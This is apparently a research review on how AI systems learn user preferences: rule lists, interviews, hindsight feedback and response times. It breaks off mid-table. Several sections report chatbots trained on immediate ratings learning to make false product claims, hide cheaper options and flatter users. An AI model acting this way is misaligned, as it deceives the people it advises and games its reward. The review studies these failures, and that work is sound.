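GATE stores what it learns as a transcript, which the model has to interpret again for every decision. CLIPR, which Hyk and Saisubramanian present in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, turns the conversation into a numbered list of rules. It first asks the person about preference dimensions that its example situations don't settle. A language model then writes the rules from both the answers and the examples, so that the rules fit the decisions the system will face. People can read the list, and in tests with several models, many of the rules learned by one worked well for the others.

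Writing rules can also introduce errors. In one published excerpt, a user says to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, but the resulting rule is to avoid it after lunch. An assistant following that rule would withhold a 1 pm coffee the user was happy to have. A model can also misapply a correct rule. In a sample response in the paper, the rules forbid caffeine after midday, but the model serves iced tea at 3 pm, describing it as nearly caffeine-free.

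CLIPR therefore checks its own performance. The user accepts or corrects each decision, and the system compares its latest accuracy with its average so far. If accuracy falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average, a language model decides whether the rules are likely to be at fault and whether to ask the user. With an average of 80% and a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, the threshold would be 65%. Before adopting a revised list, CLIPR tests the new rules on the decisions it has made since the last revision and rejects them if they would have done worse than the current ones.

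Hyk and Saisubramanian tested this with simulated users. They started CLIPR with either no rules or rules opposite to the user's preferences, and in both cases feedback raised its accuracy significantly above that of a model with no preference information. In other tests, a simulated user gave misleading answers to CLIPR's follow-up questions. CLIPR accepted 8 of the 33 revisions proposed in these tests, and its replay check, which tests new rules against the user's corrected past decisions, improved accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. However, this recovery depends on accurate corrections. In these tests, CLIPR still received the right answer for each past decision. If a user corrected decisions carelessly, the replay check would test new rules against wrong answers.

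The study with people had 30 participants aged 18 to 30, who each used CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER (which learns from edits) in random order. CLIPR and GATE could ask up to five questions at the start. The test had 14 kitchen decisions similar to the examples and 41 that changed the setting or the objects.

| Type of decision | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar to the examples | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
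| New settings or objects | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

CLIPR's lead over GATE on similar decisions was significant, at about two decisions out of 14. On new decisions the lead was less than one out of 41, and Hyk and Saisubramanian report a significant advantage only over CIPHER. Unlike GATE, CLIPR could also ask for clarification when its accuracy dropped, so the study doesn't isolate the benefit of writing rules. In a test with a simulated user and up to 15 questions, GATE got all 14 similar decisions right while CLIPR averaged 94.6%, so a plain transcript can evidently be good enough if it contains the right answers.

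The study also kept the preference profile fixed across the three methods so that changes of mind would not affect the comparison. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out one of the main difficulties with real people, which is that their preferences change. Hyk and Saisubramanian say that their method assumes stable preferences.

### Longer interviews and fixed questions

Several larger studies have tested whether longer interviews help a model predict what a particular person will do. In the largest, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to more than 1,000 American adults for two hours each. Participants then completed surveys and experiments twice, two weeks apart, which showed how consistent they were. Simulations based on the interviews predicted people's answers better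 than those based only on demographics.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, raise two objections to this result. The first is that the interviews covered many of the same subjects as the surveys, such as politics and family, so some survey answers may have been close to things people had already said in the interviews. Park and colleagues screened the survey questions for such overlap in their supplementary material. The second objection is that the interviews followed a largely scripted plan and had no comparison group with fixed questions, so the study can't show whether adapting to the answers helped.

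Deng and colleagues compared adaptive interviews with fixed questions in a preregistered study of homeowners' views on windows and doors. They randomly assigned participants to an interview with GPT-5.1, which asked follow-up questions (139 usable interviews), or to fixed questions on the same topics (154). People in the adaptive interviews spoke for 8.1 minutes on average, compared with 4.3 minutes for the fixed questions, and their interviews revealed 238 distinct customer needs, compared with 188. But when a model used each person's interview to predict how they would rate advertisements they had not discussed, its accuracy was 0.743 with adaptive interviews, 0.742 with fixed questions, and about 0.73 with demographics alone.

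The extra material helped show what customers in general might want, which is a different task from predicting one person's reaction. Someone can talk at length about draughts and installation costs without revealing whether a particular commercial will appeal to them. Adding the person's response to one commercial did improve predictions of how they would rate another. Whether a question resembles the decision may therefore matter more than whether it follows up on the previous answer. This would also explain why GATE did well on articles, since its questions were about the same kind of choice as the test.

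Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, found even less benefit for difficult personal decisions. They had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten core questions about their lives and three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas in which values conflict, and GPT-5 tried to predict these answers from different parts of the interview.

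| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| Answers to the ten core questions | 39.5% |
| Full interview with follow-ups | 40.0% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

The sample is small, but the confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points, either from the core questions or from adding the follow-ups to them. For the 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-up questions, the result was 40.2% with adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with fixed ones.

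To find the cause, Su and colleagues then had a second language model examine 453 wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript to distinguish the person's choice from the alternatives. For example, someone might say in the interview that they value both honesty and loyalty. That is relevant to whether they would report a friend for cheating on expenses, but it doesn't show which value they would put first. The interviews did reveal something about people, since the follow-ups raised the success rate at identifying their self-reported personality type from 33% to 54%.

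Asking about specific conflicts is the obvious remedy, but it may not work. The four fixed follow-ups partly did this, for example by asking about a compromise the person had been forced to make. GPT-5 often cited the answers but didn't become more accurate. Su and colleagues suggest questions that are even closer to the decision. However, GATE's moral questions were about the same act as the test, and they did no better than a written prompt.

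### When a question influences the answer

An interviewer can change people's views while trying to discover them. To check for this, Li and colleagues compared the share of people who said yes to each test case between those who had talked to GPT-4 and those who had written a prompt. The shares were similar, and they concluded that the interviews had not shifted preferences.

Comparing the groups' answers gives only weak evidence about whether the interviews changed individuals' views. If the interviews persuaded five people that stealing bread is acceptable and five others that it is not, the share saying yes would stay the same even though ten people had changed their minds. The groups were also small. In the moral task, 30 people wrote prompts and 91 talked to GPT-4, so chance alone could produce a difference of about 20 percentage points on a single question. Writing a prompt may also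 change someone's views, and the comparison had no group that neither wrote a prompt nor was interviewed. A stronger test would ask people the same questions before and after the interview, and ask a control group those questions twice with no interview in between.

The model's questions may influence people's views. *SparkMe* (2026), which describes an AI system for research interviews, defines a leading question as one that introduces new content, contains presuppositions or evaluates the person's reply. By this definition, GATE's invented examples are leading by design, as are many of its yes-or-no questions. Li and colleagues count it as an advantage that the questions raised issues people had not considered, but raising a new issue can change someone's view as well as help them express it.

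One of the published transcripts shows how this could happen. GPT-4 asked how extreme hunger or poverty affects the ethics of stealing bread, and the participant replied that stealing to survive isn't immoral. GPT-4 then asked about society's role in driving people to steal. Both questions draw attention to reasons for excusing the theft. Questions about a struggling baker might have led the same person to a stricter answer, and the transcript can't show which answer is closer to what they thought beforehand.

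The interviewer's manner could have a similar effect. When the participant in the Mixtral interview mentioned running, the model evaluated the answer by replying that this was great to hear. Kirk and colleagues found that training chatbots on people's preferences made them more flattering and more likely to build a relationship with the user, and that people rewarded this in the short term. They didn't test interviewers, but an interviewer trained for approval might learn to encourage whatever the person says first.

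Careful design can limit the problem but not remove it. An interviewer can begin with open questions, record which ideas the person raised unprompted, and balance any suggestion with one that points the other way. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) studied tools that propose attributes for people to accept or reject, and analysed data from 32 participants. Its instructions told participants that accepting an attribute meant only that it was relevant to their preferences, and its protocol included asking them why they had rejected a proposal. Even so, accepting a suggestion is weaker evidence than raising the same point unprompted.

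### Next answers and considered wishes

The GATE, Park and Su experiments all treat a person's later answers as the truth, but those answers may not express what the person would want after thinking it over.

Suppose someone tells an interviewer that they want to stop reading celebrity gossip, then says yes to a gossip headline in the test. A system scores higher if it predicts the yes than if it relies on the statement. But predicting the yes serves the person better only if that is the answer they would stand by, which the test doesn't measure. In the email task, it was reasonable to trust the later judgement, because the participant who wrote the rule about ".com or co.uk" had probably just forgotten about other endings. In the gossip example, the person may have thought more carefully about the earlier statement.

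People can also be wrong about their own preferences, as *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) concludes. Participants in the study played a project manager. They saw 15 pairs of emails, chose which one in each pair they would rather have AI draft, and explained why. If people's explanations don't match their choices, an interviewer that asks only for explanations will learn the wrong rule. But a mismatch doesn't show that the person would endorse the choice, particularly when they are choosing on behalf of an imaginary manager.

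Park and colleagues repeated their questions two weeks later, which shows whether answers are stable. But a person can give the same hasty answer twice, or abandon a stable one after hearing a good argument against it. A test of considered wishes would have to show people where their statements and choices conflict, let them hear the case for each side, and ask whether a system should follow the statement or the choice. CLIPR comes closest because people could read the rules it had inferred, and 29 of 30 participants agreed that the rules described their preferences accurately. But the GATE participants who wrote prompts were also fairly satisfied with their own descriptions until they saw the test cases.

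## Experiments that ask for feedback after the outcome is known

People often can't judge advice properly until they know how it turned out. A shopper who chooses a television with a chatbot's help can rate the conversation immediately, but has to use the television to find out whether the advice was good. The immediate rating is therefore partly a forecast, and the chatbot's answer influences it. A chatbot that claims the cheapest set has every feature the shopper wants will tend to get a high rating, even if the claim is false.

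Labellers' forecasts affect their feedback. In the human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, people's beliefs about an AI agent's capabilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred, and simple interventions could shift those beliefs. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on immediate ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic. They propose that judges see the outcome before giving feedback. Immediate ratings have this problem even when the judge has read the whole conversation, whereas Lang and colleagues studied judges who could not observe everything the AI did.

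### Foresight value and hindsight value

After a conversation, the person has a state of mind z, which includes their beliefs about the products. The world is in some state s, which includes the facts about those products. Given the person's preferences θ, let EU(s, z; θ) be the utility they can expect if the world is in state s and they act on state of mind z. It adds up the rewards from their later actions, with a discount for rewards that arrive later. Liang and colleagues define two averages of this quantity:

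foresight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here b is what the person believes about the world after the conversation. P is the prediction of a world model, a program that simulates what happens next, and w is the information the world model has. The person's state of mind affects both values because it determines what they buy. In the foresight value it also determines how good the purchase looks, so a chatbot can raise this value just by changing the person's beliefs. To raise the hindsight value, the chatbot has to change what the person does. This is true only if w leaves out the chatbot's claims, so a language model that serves as the world model must not have the conversation in its input.

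### A television with 8K resolution

Liang and colleagues measure utility in their shopping task as follows:

- 0 if the shopper buys nothing
- −1 if the item fails the shopper's requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid

In one of their examples, a shopper wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Televisions A and C both have 8K, and cost $1,860 and $1,438 respectively. Television B costs $1,010, but its resolution is not specified. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the shopper that B had 8K, and the shopper chose B. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended C. Buying C gives a utility of 1, and buying A gives 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77. Buying B gives −1 if it turns out not to have 8K.

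Now suppose the world model gives B a 30% chance of having 8K after all, and a shopper who hears that B's resolution is unknown believes the same.

| What the chatbot tells the shopper | Purchase | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B has 8K | B | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| B's resolution is unknown | C | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A shopper who believes the false claim expects a utility of 1,010/1,010, or 1, but the purchase's hindsight value is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.40. C has a utility of 1 if B lacks 8K and 0.70 if B has it, which averages 0.91. Raters would therefore favour the false claim if they went by foresight value, but would favour the honest answer by a wide margin if they went by hindsight value.

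Liang and colleagues point out that even if the world model is inaccurate, the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the facts, because its answer doesn't affect the world model's errors. But those errors can still lead to the wrong reward. If the world model gave B more than an 87% chance of having 8K, the hindsight value would also be higher for the false claim.

### Training on simulated outcomes

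Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) changes one step of ordinary RLHF by collecting feedback after a simulated outcome. The chatbot gives advice, a simulated shopper makes a decision, and the world model simulates what happens next. A judge who knows the outcome then compares the chatbot's service with that of another chatbot, and the developer trains on these comparisons in the usual way. The judge learns either limited information, such as whether the purchased item met the requirement ("partial hindsight"), or everything ("oracle hindsight").

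During training, feedback came from Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, rather than from people. It played both the shopper and the judge, and usually also served as the world model. The chatbots were two much smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings rescaled from −1 to 1. PPO is a standard algorithm that trains against a separate reward model.

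| Training algorithm | Feedback | Rating | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, with the chatbot's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate feedback produced almost perfect ratings, but the advice left simulated shoppers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing, which would have given a utility of 0. The average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of them bought something unsuitable. Hindsight feedback made the average positive, even when a small and less accurate model simulated the outcomes, though 0.18 is still low. For restaurants and courses, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility.

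A follow-up by the same group, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined what the chatbots had learned to do by controlling the information Llama-3-8B had about the cheapest item in each shopping scenario. Before training on immediate satisfaction, the model claimed that the item had the desired feature in 20.9% of cases where this was unknown and 11.8% of cases where the feature was absent. After training, these figures rose to 84.5% and 67.9%. Multiple-choice questions about the same facts suggested that the model had not become much worse at identifying the truth, but its claims had become less dependent on it.

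Partial hindsight leaves some room for misleading advice. In one published example, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The shopper bought it and got a utility of 770/950, or 0.81. A judge who learns only that the purchased dishwasher has adjustable racks has no reason to rate the chatbot lower for concealing the cheaper one.

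The effects also extended beyond shopping, although these models were fine-tuned only on shopping data. On one set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback. This suggests that the gains in accuracy from hindsight training carry over somewhat to other tasks.

### The study with 200 people

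Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with people recruited online. They had trained one version on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight, both with direct preference optimisation. In each of ten shopping scenarios chosen at random from their test set, ten people used one version and ten used the other.

Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and saw a list of items with hidden features. They could ask the chatbot about the feature or the price, and it gave replies the researchers had generated in advance. They then decided whether to buy something and rated the service. Only buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

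| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

One of the two chatbots left people worse off on average than buying nothing, but a developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have thought the two equally good. The utility gap was 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.80 if we treat all 200 participants as independent. They were not quite independent, because people in the same group and scenario drew on the same prepared replies. The study therefore gives better evidence about how people respond to these ten scenarios than about how the chatbots would do with other products.

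Immediate ratings correlated significantly with utility among people who used the chatbot trained on hindsight, but not among those who used the other chatbot. A developer who finds that ratings track outcomes therefore can't assume they always will, because training on the ratings can destroy the relationship.

This makes the experiment unusually direct evidence about misspecification. Most of the interview studies tested whether a system could predict a person's next answer, and none trained a system to pursue what it had inferred. In this experiment, the researchers learned two objectives from feedback, optimised a chatbot for each, and compared outcomes for the people who took the advice. They measured utility from the product facts and the assigned requirement, so it didn't depend on anyone's satisfaction.

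### How far the shopping result generalises

The assigned requirement makes utility easy to measure, but it also removes much of the difficulty of finding out what people want, because participants knew exactly what they were supposed to need and could ask about it directly. A real buyer might discover after a month that the resolution doesn't matter to them and that the remote control is infuriating. Hindsight feedback from real owners could reveal such latent preferences, whereas a simulation would reveal them only if the world model predicted them.

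The result also combines the effects of timing and information. Judges who had seen the product facts before the purchase could probably have caught many of the same false claims. Where those facts are already available, showing them to judges would be easier than waiting for an outcome. Hindsight has a clearer advantage when nobody can know the facts in advance, such as whether someone will enjoy a course.

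Liang and colleagues checked their artificial judge against people in a separate study, with 30 participants in each of ten scenarios. The judge's choice of chatbot matched the majority's in all ten, and its actions matched those of participants 95% of the time. Ten scenarios provide limited evidence, since a judge that agreed with majorities only 75% of the time would still match all ten about 6% of the time. Comparing the judge with the majority also hides disagreement among participants.

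It is also uncertain how badly immediate feedback would affect a large commercial model, whose training usually has several goals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tested a preference model about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The test used 360 artificial prompts that invited the assistant to endorse a doubtful belief or take over a personal decision. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not substantially change the share that did either. Training on immediate satisfaction alone may therefore do more harm than the training large developers use, though this preference model did not reliably discourage the behaviour either. The test also selected answers rather than fully training a model, and the grader was noisy.

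No independent group seems to have replicated the RLHS experiment, but other researchers have tried related signals. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the person's next message as hindsight. If someone asks for a yes-or-no answer and then complains "I said YES or NO only", the method compares how likely the model's original words are with and without knowledge of the complaint, and treats words that the complaint makes less likely as mistakes. The method uses real reactions and needs no separate rating, but it can't catch a false claim about a television that the person discovers only when the television arrives.

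### Outcomes that take weeks or years

A follow-up that ends too early will miss later costs. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a comparison of two policies can miss after N steps:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10. A follow-up of 10 steps could miss a difference of up to 3.1, while one of 50 steps could miss at most 0.05. The follow-up has to be longer if the person cares more about the distant future.

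*Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, notes that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes and struggle to turn them into frequent training signals. Past data can remove the wait for some slow outcomes. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model to forecast events whose results researchers already know, while withholding information from after the forecast date. The rewards depend on what happened rather than on a judge's opinion. But the method scores forecasts, and knowing that an event occurred doesn't show whether different advice would have served someone better.

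Asking people about advice again a few weeks later doesn't settle whether it helped them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a personal problem or their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, and they rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't followed it. But the hobbies group showed the same one-point difference, and the two groups' well-being did not differ at follow-up.

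People who are ready to make a change may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. A reward model trained on their later ratings could therefore reward the chatbot for an improvement that would have happened anyway. Researchers can avoid this by assigning different advice at random and comparing everyone in each group, including those who ignored the advice. The RLHS study did this with its two chatbots.

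### Hindsight that is wrong or incomplete

Knowing the outcome can also distort a judgement. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) lists outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it happened to turn out, among the well-evidenced cognitive biases. In the television example, the false claim leads to a good purchase 30% of the time, and those buyers may rate the chatbot highly. Averaging over many outcomes corrects for luck, but comparisons between single outcomes can still mislead. Suppose one piece of advice yields 1 with 99% probability and −1,000 otherwise, while another always yields 0.9. A judge who always picks the better outcome will prefer the first 99% of the time, even though it yields about −9 on average.

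A more basic difficulty is that some people never discover that the advice was bad. Sharma and colleagues used an automated system to analyse more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Users were less likely than average to give a thumbs-up when there were signs that they had acted on the AI's words against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and regretting it. But ratings were higher than average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. In the cases the researchers examined, most of these users still held the belief, even after some had ended relationships or lost money.

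These ratings are only suggestive, because the system often relied on expressions of regret to classify an action as harmful, and it would have missed any regret that the person didn't express in the conversation. Still, the contrast shows that hindsight feedback depends on the person being able to recognise a bad outcome. A buyer can read the resolution on the box, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may interpret every later event as confirmation.

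For other outcomes, people may disagree about what counts as bad even when they know all the facts. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) proposes judging AI by its long-term effects on cognitive capacity, relationships, emotional well-being, and agency and identity. What is good for one of these may be bad for another, or may conflict with what the person wanted at the time. A student who has an AI assistant write an essay may be grateful when the grade arrives but regret it a year later, having never learned to write one. If the student then takes a job that involves no writing, the regret may fade. Choosing when to ask the student is therefore partly choosing which of the student's judgements should count. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends that researchers specify which changes would count as adverse and why. It also warns that no single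 score can settle every question about a person's interests.

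## Response-time studies: inferring how strongly someone prefers an option

The hindsight studies improved feedback by giving people more information before they judged. Other researchers try to learn more from each choice by recording how long it takes. Two café customers may both pick tea over coffee, one immediately and the other after some hesitation. Their choices are identical, but the quick customer probably has the stronger preference. Timing the choice requires no extra questions or effort from the customer.

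A choice shows which option someone prefers but reveals little about how strongly they prefer it. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, explain why an assistant needs to know both. Suppose a user prefers an excellent restaurant to a mediocre one, but the excellent one is often full. Whether to risk going there depends on how much better the user thinks it is. Preference strength can also be used to infer the results of comparisons nobody made. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, they should prefer B to C. Strength matters for pooled data too, because counting choices gives mild and intense preferences the same weight.

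### How the drift-diffusion model links choices and times

Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to explain how people make quick decisions. In its simplest version, evidence about options A and B starts at 0 and drifts at an average rate v, which equals A's utility minus B's. Random noise also pushes the evidence up and down. The person picks A when the evidence reaches +a and B when it reaches −a. The barrier a represents caution, since a higher barrier takes longer to reach but makes mistakes rarer.

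The chance of choosing A, written p, follows from a quantity whose average never changes. This is exp(−2v × evidence), which starts at 1. Drift lowers its average exactly as fast as noise raises it, so the average is still 1 when the person decides. At that point the evidence is either a or −a:

p × exp(−2av) + (1 − p) × exp(2av) = 1

Solving this gives p = 1/(1 + exp(−2av)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reliability β equal to 2a. If we code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then:

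mean choice = 2p − 1 = tanh(av)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1 and flattens at both ends. To find the mean time, note that the noise averages out to zero, so the mean evidence at the moment of decision is v times the mean time. It is also a times the mean choice, because every decision happens at +a or −a. Therefore:

mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

mean choice / mean time = v/a

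Dividing by time cancels the flattening curve and leaves a number proportional to the strength of the preference. The table shows this for a = 1.

| Strength v | How often the person picks A | Mean choice | Mean time | Mean choice / mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2 |
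| 3 | 99.8% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 3 |

Raising v from 2 to 3 moves the choice rate only from 98.2% to 99.8%, but the mean time falls by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33. Choices alone can't easily separate these two cases, because someone with v = 2 has a 16% chance of picking A in all of 100 choices.

Response times can also distinguish the two judges from the discussion of human error, who both pick their preferred option 73% of the time. The careless judge with a strong preference (β = 0.5, gap 2) has a barrier of 0.25 and takes 0.06 units of time on average. The average judge with a milder preference (β = 1, gap 1) has a barrier of 0.5 and takes 0.23 units. This comparison assumes both judges' evidence is equally noisy. Doubling someone's drift, barrier and noise together would change neither their choices nor their times, so the model sets the noise to 1 for everyone.

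### Finding a favourite within a time limit

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the example of an online shop that shows people one product at a time. Most people skip almost everything, so their choices reveal little, but a quick skip suggests stronger dislike than a slow one. For each pair of options, their method divides the average choice by the average response time, then fits a linear regression to these ratios to estimate how much each feature of an option matters.

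Response times help more when preferences are stronger. For a single pair with a = 1, their formulas imply that a learner that ignores response times needs 1.8 times as many answers to reach the same precision when v = 1, about 7 times as many when v = 2, and about 34 times as many when v = 3. When the person has no preference, response times don't improve precision.

Li, Zhang and colleagues built this estimate into a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses what to ask and learns from the answers. The algorithm had a fixed amount of the person's time, dropped the least promising options after each round, and recommended one at the end. The researchers tested it using data from three experiments, in which 42 people chose between food gambles, 31 compared snacks with a reference snack, and 39 chose between pairs of snacks. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person's real choices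 and response times, then used the model to simulate answers and response times for the algorithm's questions.

Using response times made a wrong recommendation less likely in all three sets of simulations. The researchers plot the gain for each time budget but don't summarize it in one number. They also tried a choice-only algorithm that concentrated on close calls, where choices are most informative. It did worse than one that spread its questions more evenly, because close calls take people longest to answer and the algorithm has to guess in advance which ones they are.

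These simulations use realistic values for each person's speed and caution, and they show how useful response times are if the diffusion model is right. As evidence that the model fits people, Li, Zhang and colleagues cite Clithero (2018), who collected one of the snack datasets and found that a drift-diffusion model predicted choice probabilities more accurately than a standard choice-only model.

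### Learning from comparisons that nobody repeats

The ratio of average choice to average response time is most reliable when people answer the same question several times. Datasets for training chatbots and image generators rarely include the same pair more than once, and dividing a single choice by its response time works poorly because a very quick answer produces a very large ratio.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, instead train a model to predict the average time t for each pair. An error in this prediction could distort the reward. Suppose the true gap is 2, so the mean choice is 0.964 and the mean time is 0.482, but the model predicts a time of 0.530. Simple division then gives 0.964/0.530, or 1.82. To correct for this, they also fit a rough reward model to the choices alone and use its estimate of the gap, r₀:

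r = (mean choice − (mean time − t) × r₀) / t

If r₀ is 1.8, the corrected estimate is (0.964 + 0.048 × 1.8)/0.530, or 1.98. The remaining error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it is small when both are roughly right. Statisticians call this property orthogonality. In practice, the method trains the final reward model on a loss function that has this formula as its solution, so it doesn't need averages for each pair.

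Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, the error of learning from choices alone grows exponentially with reward size, while their method's error grows only polynomially. As in the bandit study, large rewards make choices nearly unanimous, but response times still vary.

All the response times in the experiments were simulated. One experiment used real images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 examples, but an existing scoring model supplied the true rewards and a diffusion process generated both the choices and the times. In another test, with 2,000 comparisons and a barrier unknown to the learner, adding response times reduced the squared error in the reward by 29% at the lowest barrier and 50% at the highest. Regret, the reward lost by picking the worse option, fell by only 15% and 18% at those barriers. The uncorrected version of the method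 had almost the same regret, so the correction helped more with measuring preference strength than with picking the better option.

### Using only the order of the times

ResponseRank doesn't rely on the diffusion formula. It assumes only that, within a group of similar comparisons, a faster answer indicates a stronger preference. The method groups comparisons by annotator, and if necessary by text length or labelling session, then ranks each group from fastest to slowest. It adds an imaginary item with a score of 0 at the bottom of every ranking and looks for rewards that make the rankings probable. For a group of two comparisons:

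P(ranking) = exp(s₁)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂)/(exp(s₂) + 1)

Here s₁ is the reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers in the faster comparison, and s₂ is the gap in the slower one. Each 1 in the formula comes from the item with a score of 0. If s₁ is 3 and s₂ is 1, the ranking has a probability of 62%, but swapping the two values lowers it to 11%. The Bradley–Terry model gives both assignments the same likelihood because it ignores which comparison was faster. When a group contains only one comparison, ResponseRank reduces to Bradley–Terry, so developers can include comparisons without recorded times.

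Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on small simulated datasets of 50 comparisons, divided into five groups with different response speeds. It matched the Bradley–Terry model's results with 61% to 83% of the data. When the diffusion model generated the answers, accuracy on new comparisons rose from 76.3% without response times to 77.7% with them. In another simulation, where response times tracked preference strength more closely, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 80.8%. These gains depended on ranking comparisons within each group. When the researchers ranked all the comparisons together, accuracy fell to 69.9% and 71.0%, lower than without response times.

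They then used real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers. The times did not help, even though the method compared each annotator only with themselves and accounted for text length. The researchers suspect this was because the recorded time covered much more than the choice. Annotators also had to say how strong their preference was, rate several qualities and give reasons.

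ResponseRank did improve when agreement between annotators replaced time as the measure of strength. It scored 3.0 percentage points higher than the Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. This supports the ranking method but not the use of response times. Agreement also costs much more to collect because several people must judge each pair. Annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

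### Adapting to a new person

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies a model that reads some of a new person's choices and predicts their next one without retraining. It concludes that this is impossible from choices alone if the person's preferences differ from those in the training data, but possible with response times as well.

Their proof applies to a simple one-layer transformer, which averages the person's choices and multiplies the result by weights fixed during training. Suppose one person values a feature at 1 and another values it at 4. With the barrier at 0.5, as in the paper, their mean choices are 0.46 and 0.96. A weight of 2.16 turns 0.46 into the correct value of 1, but it turns 0.96 into about 2.1 instead of 4. Dividing each mean choice by the person's mean response time gives 2 and 8, so a single weight of 0.5 recovers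 both values. Mean choices level off as preferences get stronger, and with several features this can also distort the features' relative importance and lead to wrong predictions about which option the person will choose.

The theorem is therefore narrower than the conclusion. It shows only that one simple network with fixed weights can't extract the missing information from the choices. The choices still contain that information, and ordinary logistic regression on enough of the new person's choices would recover both values. The positive result also relies on averaging the choices and response times of many people who share the same preferences, a condition that may be hard to meet.

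In simulations, adding response times raised accuracy for unfamiliar preferences from 78.3% to 89.1% with the simple network and from 69.4% to 87.5% with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For people similar to those in the training data, however, adding response times lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 87.8% with the simple network and from 92.5% to 90.5% with GPT-2.

Sun and colleagues also used the real choices and response times of the 42 people in the food-gamble experiment. They trained GPT-2 on most of the participants and treated a few others as a new type of person. With four example choices, adding response times raised accuracy for the new type from 58.1% to 60.5%. With 16 examples, it rose from 63.1% to 70.5%. This is the only gain in the four studies that came from real response times. The conditions were favourable, since participants compared foods in a laboratory and the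 model received their earlier ratings of every food. Response times are harder to use when annotators compare long chatbot answers at home, as the MultiPref result shows.

### What breaks the link between speed and strength

A slow answer can have many causes besides a weak preference. The methods deal with some of these better than others.

| Cause | What the methods do | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
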